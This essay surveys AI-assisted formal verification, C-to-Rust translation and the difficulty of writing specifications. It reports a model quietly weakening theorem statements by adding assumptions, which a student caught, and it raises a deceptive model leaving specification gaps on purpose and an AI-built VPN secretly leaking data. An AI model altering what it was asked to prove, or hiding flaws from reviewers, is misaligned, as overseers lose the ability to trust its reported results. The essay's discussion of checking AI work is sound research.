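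The direction of the errors is somewhat reassuring, because wrongly allowing null makes the Rust code clumsier, whereas wrongly ruling it out can trigger undefined behaviour when outside code passes a null. But six cases are very few, and even if they were a random sample, a model with an error rate of 39% would get six in a row right about one time in twenty. The experiment had no automatic check on the model's answers, and some of the mistakes were silly. GPT-4o's answer for one function was that it never followed the pointer `con`, although the function contains `con->write_queue`. The team concluded that such answers are usable only where something else checks them or where errors do no harm. The analysis also cost more than $100 for this one program, though the team expected to reduce that to $10 or less.

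CNnotator, which Twain Byrnes built as an intern at Galois in 2025, uses a language model to annotate C functions and then tests the annotations. The model writes each annotation in CN, a specification language for C, and describes the memory the function needs and the memory it hands back. The CN tool then builds a memory state that fits the description, runs the function and checks at each stage that it manages memory correctly. If the check fails, the model tries again. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* reports that OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 28 of 31 functions at the first attempt and on 30 within three. The older GPT-4o succeeded on 65% at the first attempt.

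These are tests, so they cover only the memory states that CN tried. CN can also prove an annotation correct for every state, using Cerberus to translate the C code into a simpler language and an SMT solver to reason about it. Byrnes left that feature out because it would have required loop invariants and other annotations inside each function. CNnotator therefore gives much better evidence than an unchecked answer from GPT-4o, but not the guarantee that safe Rust gives. The 31 functions are also an easy test, since Byrnes and two language models wrote some of them.

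A smaller Galois experiment had a stricter check than either. C programmers use macros, abbreviations that the compiler expands, and C2Rust writes out every expansion in full. In one video decoder, this turned 953 lines of C into 4,303 lines of Rust. *LLMs are Useful for Small Problems* (Dodds, 2024) describes how GPT-4 proposed Rust macros to shorten the code again. The Rust compiler then converted both versions to its internal form, and if the two forms were identical, the change was correct. The model reconstructed all 20 macros and put back 46 of 60 uses. The check can be this strict because it only tests whether two pieces of code are the same, so nobody has to describe what the code should do.

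### Tools that connect Rust and C to Lean

Aeneas, the translator that Microsoft uses for SymCrypt, has become the main route from Rust to Lean. Because the borrow checker guarantees that only one piece of code can change a value at a time, Aeneas can replace the change with a function that takes the old value and returns the new one, so memory doesn't have to appear in the proof.

A simplified version of one SymCrypt function finds the remainder when *x* is divided by 3,329, provided *x* is less than twice 3,329. Division is slow, so the function multiplies *x* by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 bits to get a quotient *q*, and returns *x* − 3,329*q*. For *x* = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671. In the Lean version, each multiplication and subtraction can fail if the result does not fit in 64 bits, so the proof must show that this never happens and that the remainder is correct.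 Vojdani's Dafny model left out this kind of size limit.

Aeneas doesn't support raw pointers or concurrency, and has only limited support for unsafe Rust. Engineers therefore can't translate old C with C2Rust and pass the result to Aeneas, because C2Rust's output is full of raw pointers. Google's Anneal tries to fill this gap by letting developers write Lean specifications in the comments of unsafe Rust code. When Anneal can't analyse an unsafe operation, the developer states its behaviour as an axiom, which adds to the trusted base. In a Lean discussion, Ho (2025) explained that Microsoft's team ports C to Rust once, by hand or with a tool called Scylla, and then discards the original. Clients who still need C get a version generated from the Rust.

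AI has made this much faster. Early in the project, Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify one layer of an encryption algorithm. By September 2026, an agent could formalize, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. The agents also find the loop invariants. In May, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, still had to find those by hand, though they used different provers and had AI proofs of only two theorems.

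Other projects connect the proof to the code by testing. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) also uses Aeneas, but adds tests that compare the Lean program with the Rust original. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) has agents translate C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean and then validates each translation against its original. Amazon's engineers proved properties of a model of Cedar, the company's language for access rules, wrote the production code in ordinary Rust and compared the two on millions of generated inputs. According to Vojdani, the proofs uncovered 4 bugs and the testing another 21.

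Most systems that translate C to Rust also rely on tests to show that the Rust program behaves like the original, and tests can miss rare differences. *Heimdall* requires a formal equivalence check instead, but it handles only eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) pursues the same goal by comparing the two programs in the intermediate code that C and Rust compilers share.

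All this covers far less code than the tens of millions of lines Dodds had in mind. Ten million lines would be about 600 times the size of the verified SymCrypt code. For memory safety alone, Anthropic's approach may scale better, because it leaves the C code unchanged and proves properties of the compiled code. But by OpenNET's figures, such a proof takes about 33 lines per machine instruction, and it must be repaired for each new release. Repeating a Rust compiler's safety check takes almost no work.

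Dodds's hope for coding tools that deliver a proof with each change is closer to being realized. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the Lean version of CompCert produce faster programs, on condition that the correctness theorem still held. The agent completed 106 variants that passed the full compiler and proof builds. Programs compiled with the best variant ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled with the original CompCert, though part of that difference was there before the agent started. The agent could change the compiler this freely because CompCert's developers had long ago written down what a correct compiler must do, which nobody has done for most software.

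## The difficulty of saying what the code should do

A specification can be wrong even when everyone knows what the program is for. Suppose a user asks an AI for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the result must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The AI could deliver that useless function with a valid proof that it meets the specification, and Lean would accept the proof.

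If the user adds that the result must be as long as the input, a function that returns only zeros still passes. If the result must also contain the same numbers as the input, a function can still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The user has to require that each number appears in the result exactly as often as in the input, which is true of only one list in ascending order.

*Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar, mentions sorting as an example of a complete specification. But even this specification doesn't limit how long the function takes. A function could satisfy it by trying every ordering until it finds the right one, and a list of 20 items has about 2.4 quintillion orderings. If the function sorts customers by surname, the specification also doesn't determine which of two Smiths comes first. Their order matters to a user who has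 already sorted the list by first name, but probably not to other users.

### Difficult or merely expensive

In *Specifications Don't Exist*, a July 2025 essay for Galois, Dodds argues that most systems have no formal specification, and that there is reason to believe nobody can write a precise and coherent one for them.

Dodds imagines aliens who will spare humanity only if it delivers a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, within a year. Governments could hire Xavier Leroy, who led the work on the verified C compiler CompCert, and warehouses full of mathematicians. Dodds bets that they would succeed for less than the $2.2–2.4 billion spent on one series of Marvel films. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, nobody could start, because nobody has defined what a browser is. Verifying GCC is "merely expensive", and Dodds hypothesizes that the same is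 true of any system with a good specification.

He lists five characteristics that the most useful specifications tend to share:

- They use relatively simple mathematics.
- People or tools can reason about the system from the specification alone.
- There is a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, and the specification describes what happens at that boundary.
- The system's designers and users broadly agree that it should match the specification.
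- The specification changes little when the system does.

Encryption algorithms do well on all five. An algorithm takes a key and a message and returns scrambled text, and a published standard defines the result exactly. Everyone has to follow the standard to read each other's messages. A compiler has to produce code that behaves as the source program does, no matter how it optimizes that code. A microkernel offers other programs a small set of operations, so its boundary is clear.

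Users' expectations determine much of what a browser or word processor should do. Developers may record them in user stories, such as "I can reopen a tab I closed by mistake", which are hard to express formally. Expectations also differ between users and change with each release.

Most systems have informal specifications, usually too many. When Dodds asks a client for the specification of a giant system, he may get a two-slide PowerPoint deck, a 7,000-page requirements document, or both. If Galois then finds that the system doesn't match it, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that the team changed it six months ago. Writing a formal specification with the client doesn't solve the problem, because the client often has no idea whether an unusual behaviour should be allowed. Engineers get by without knowing, since an informal document can be wrong in places and still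 tell a colleague what they need.

Dodds's examples are better evidence that specifications are missing than that nobody could write them. He concedes in a footnote that even compilers and kernels are easy to specify only with tools that took half a century to develop. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) argue that researchers can specify even some of the messiest old technology. The Cerberus model of C is a good example, but each such success took a large group many years. They estimate that the foundations of computing need hundreds of millions of dollars of this work, which makes it "expensive" in Dodds's terms. They also accept that some old mismatches may be infeasible to fix, and they list PDF among the formats that suffered from imprecise definition.

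### What counts as a PDF

PDF ought to be easy to specify because it has a well-maintained standard, a huge number of example files and many independent readers. Galois spent several years formalizing it for SafeDocs, a DARPA project, working closely with the PDF Association. The team built DaeDaLus, a language for describing file formats, and Dodds reports that they tested their PDF description on millions of cases.

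The trouble comes from files that break the standard. If a PDF doesn't open, the user is likely to blame the PDF reader, not the program that produced the file. Developers therefore try to make their readers open as many files as possible, and each reader repairs mistakes in its own way. Suppose a damaged file contains two versions of the same page and no valid record of which is current. One reader may show the first and another the second, so two people who open the same contract may see different terms.

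The Galois team could identify some files in a large collection of PDFs as good because they followed the standard closely, and others as bad because an attacker had corrupted them to exploit PDF-reading software. But nobody could classify most of the files, a problem the team illustrated with a diagram it called "the potato of doom".

By the end of the project, the formal specification did not describe what real PDF readers do, and it hardly could have, because they contradict one another. It also did not settle what they should do. A strict rule would reject files that people open every day without trouble, while a lenient one would have to pick one reader's repairs over all the others. Dodds concludes that PDF does not exist as a sharply defined category.

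More mathematical skill would not have helped much here. If the main developers of PDF readers agreed on how to repair damaged files, someone could write the agreement down formally, and the category would start to exist. An AI could draft the agreement and list the files that PDF readers handle differently, but the developers would still have to accept that some of their users' files would open differently than before.

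### Asking an AI to write it

Dodds has long thought that AI could help with specifications, and his 2024 slides suggest that people and AI might write them together. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, outlines how this might work. The designer supplies requirements documents, existing code and perhaps a draft. A model proposes several formal specifications, and other software checks them for problems such as contradictions. The designer then chooses between possible changes or answers questions in ordinary English, and the cycle repeats. For the sorting function, the tool might ask whether the order of two customers with the same surname matters.

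This resembles guess and check, except that no program can do the final check. Software can detect a contradiction, but the specification that allowed an empty list was consistent. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

AI does fairly well when someone has already written the requirements. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes SpecVerify, a system that turns written requirements for software-controlled machines into conditions that a verifier can check in C code. It produced fewer false reports than an established tool on the same set of problems. At the seminar that Chechik and colleagues document, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin described a harder task, in which people and AI agents both had to work out formal designs for search-and-rescue drones.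 The agents produced well-formed documents, but they committed to details too early, lost track of context and built further errors on their first ones. Castillo-Effen called the results "specifictions". These findings were preliminary and the models are now old, but the agents had trouble working out what the system should do, which SpecVerify was given in the written requirements.

When one model writes both the code and the specification, the AI is "grading its own homework", according to *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), a digest of Dodds's April 2026 lecture. If the model misunderstands the request, it may build the same misunderstanding into the specification, the code and the proof, and the checker will find nothing wrong. A deceptive model could also leave a gap in the specification on purpose. A second model could review the first one's work, but this helps only to the extent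 that the two make different mistakes.

A person has to read the specification, which may be long. According to the digest, seL4's specification is 5,000 lines, compared with about 9,000 lines of C, so reading it instead of the code saves less than half the lines.

### When the agent changes the theorem

The digest also records an objection from the audience that people often improve a specification while trying to prove it. If the proof is suspiciously easy, the specification may be too weak, and if the proof is impossible, the specification may not match the code. Someone who leaves the proof to an AI misses these warnings.

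*Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, from the University of Washington's PLSE, shows both the danger and a way around it. It describes how a student used Claude Opus 4.7 to check the theorems in a paper about how computers round numbers. The student had submitted the paper in March 2026 with handwritten proofs and had little experience with proof assistants. Claude translated the definitions into Lean and proved the first theorems in under an hour. The student then noticed that Claude had added assumptions to some of the theorem statements.

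An added assumption makes a theorem weaker. For example, a theorem about every number format might then cover only formats with at least two digits of precision. Lean can check a proof of either version, but it can't determine which one matches the claim in the paper.

The student told Claude to remove the assumptions. Claude tried to derive them from the paper's own conditions, gave up, and eventually returned a counterexample. The paper used "rounding to odd", in which a number that falls between two representable values goes to the one whose last binary digit is odd, but its definition left some cases open. The student defined the missing cases and excluded one number format. Claude then found a second counterexample, in formats with only one digit of precision. The theorem did need an extra assumption, but a weaker one than Claude had inserted.

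After half a workday, Claude had proved four of the eight theorems as stated and one with a slight modification. Two still had extra assumptions and one had no proof. Finishing all eight took nearly two workdays and more than 5,000 lines of Lean.

Claude was therefore partly right to change the statements, because not all the originals were true. Software that prevents an agent from editing a theorem, like the program Kan and colleagues used with Iris, would have left Claude trying to prove something false. The failed proofs still led to better definitions, as the audience member said they do for people, but only because the student read the statements and asked about the additions. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that the human check the question and the verifier check the answer. Here, checking the question took someone who knew the subject well enough to have written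 the paper.

### How much easier than a proof

Kleppmann is less worried about this difficulty because he expects writing specifications to take far less work than writing proofs by hand. He also expects AI to help by translating between formal and natural language, and considers the chance of losing subtleties in translation "a manageable risk".

The seL4 specification is a fortieth of the length of the proof, which supports him on the amount of work. Dodds would presumably agree about seL4, because kernels are on his list of systems that are easy to specify. For PDF, the amount of writing was never the main obstacle. A specification that somebody must connect to real code by proof is also much harder to write than one that stands alone, according to *What if the spec doesn't match the code?*, because it can't leave out as much detail.

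Kleppmann's comparison with handwritten proofs will also matter less as AI takes over the proofs. A company will then compare the work of writing and reading a specification with the work of its current testing. To find out who is right, researchers could ask several teams to specify ordinary business software with AI help, have agents prove the code correct, and count the complaints that follow. Each complaint about a program that meets its specification would count as an error in the specification. If there were few errors, and the teams spent days on the specifications instead of months, Kleppmann's optimism would be justified well beyond kernels. If the teams couldn't agree on what to write, that would support Dodds's view that it is hard to say what software should do.

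### Specifying less

We can require that a browser never corrupt memory without specifying everything else it should do. Safe Rust already guarantees this, whatever the program is for. Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries also covered a general property, since "does not crash" means the same thing for an image decoder as for a file reader. Proofs that are easy to produce can therefore help a lot with software that has no complete specification. Dodds predicts that engineers will verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, which is too pessimistic about properties like these.

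Dodds wants more specifications that are useful without being complete, and gives test cases as a model. The newsletter Computer Things explains why a test can count as a specification. A test might require a function that finds the largest number to return 3 when given 1, 3 and 2. That requirement is a statement about correctness, and nobody is likely to call it wrong. A single test like this would also have exposed the sorting function that returned an empty list, even though that function satisfied a property covering every possible input.

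Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod propose a gradual route from tests to proofs. Engineers write a partial specification as a program that decides whether a given behaviour is allowed. They can run it against their existing tests, use it to decide whether automatically generated tests pass, and attempt a proof later if they want more assurance. The benefits start on the first day, which addresses Dodds's complaint that verification takes months to show results. Testing the specification against working code reveals requirements that are too strict, because good code fails them, but not requirements that are too weak. To find those, an engineer can break the code on purpose, for example by making the sorting function return an empty list, and see whether the specification rejects it.

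Brooker (2026) likewise argues that teams should develop specifications step by step, with people deciding what to do when requirements conflict.

A program can meet a partial specification and still do harm. The lecture digest gives the example of an AI-generated VPN, a program for private internet connections, that looks plausible but secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. Such a program could be free of memory errors. To rule out the leak, someone has to specify where data may go.

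### From encryption to harmful chemicals

In his 2024 slides, Dodds ranks systems from easiest to hardest to specify: encryption algorithms, operating systems, document formats, physical systems such as nuclear reactors, web browsers, AI tools that design chemicals, and general conversational AI.

For an operating system, the requirement might be that data must not flow from high-security to low-security parts. An engineer can label all data with a security level, model each operation, and prove that no operation moves data the wrong way. The engineer still has to decide which hardware effects to include, but the requirement is clear.

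For the chemistry tool, the requirement is "Do not generate chemicals that harm humans". Proving that a guard program rejects all harmful chemicals requires a formal definition of them. If the definition is a list of a thousand poisons, the proof is easy, but it doesn't cover poisons invented later. A better definition would need a detailed model of chemistry and the human body that can handle probabilities. It would have to cover combinations, since household bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas when mixed. It would also have to reflect law and social convention, because a medicine that harms some patients may still be worth prescribing. The harm happens well outside any boundary drawn around the tool. In the terms of *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a proof closes the gap between specification and code but leaves a gap between specification and world that an attacker can exploit.

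The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is betting that AI can help close this second gap. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis for the agency, proposes building a common mathematical language for systems that involve chance, continuous motion and neural networks. AI agents and human experts would use it to write models together. A specification could then limit how much a system raises the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. It might require that a power-grid controller raise the yearly risk of a blackout by no more than one in a million.

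Such a limit is more realistic than demanding no harm at all, but it depends on the accuracy of the model that supplies the probabilities. Dodds asks whether probabilistic reasoning is valid when there is an adversary, which seems to be the most serious difficulty for the chemistry tool. If a guard wrongly accepts one request in a million, ordinary users will rarely trigger the error, but an attacker who finds such a request can send it repeatedly.

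ARIA does not claim to have solved the specification problem. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and their assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. The programme funds tools that help people state what they want and that show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on whose preferences a specification should reflect. The programme has become less ambitious about governing AI. In the first version of the thesis, from 2024, ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". In the new version, it considers timely international agreement less likely and starts with cybersecurity, which is close to the easy end of Dodds's ranking.

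Dodds and ARIA agree on what is hard, but differ on how soon AI-assisted modelling can deal with it. In 2024 Dodds saw a wide gap between the plausible applications and "science fiction", and almost no tools for systems that are hard to specify. A verified controller on a working power grid would be good evidence for ARIA's view if, over several years, it failed no more often than its model predicted, including under deliberate attack. Independent chemists could test the chemistry tool by trying to get a dangerous product past a guard that provably meets its specification, and if they kept succeeding, the specification would be at fault.

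A comparable test for conversational AI is hard to design. Chechik and colleagues describe a seminar where a working group listed what counts as a "bug" in an AI system as a key open problem. The digest of Dodds's lecture describes the more modest goal of specifying what an AI agent may access instead of how it should behave. Engineers would verify the agent's permission system, the container it runs in, the operating system and the hardware. Each of these is much easier to specify than a conversation, though the digest says the project may not be feasible. Even if the project succeeded, an agent with permission to send emails could still send fraudulent ones.
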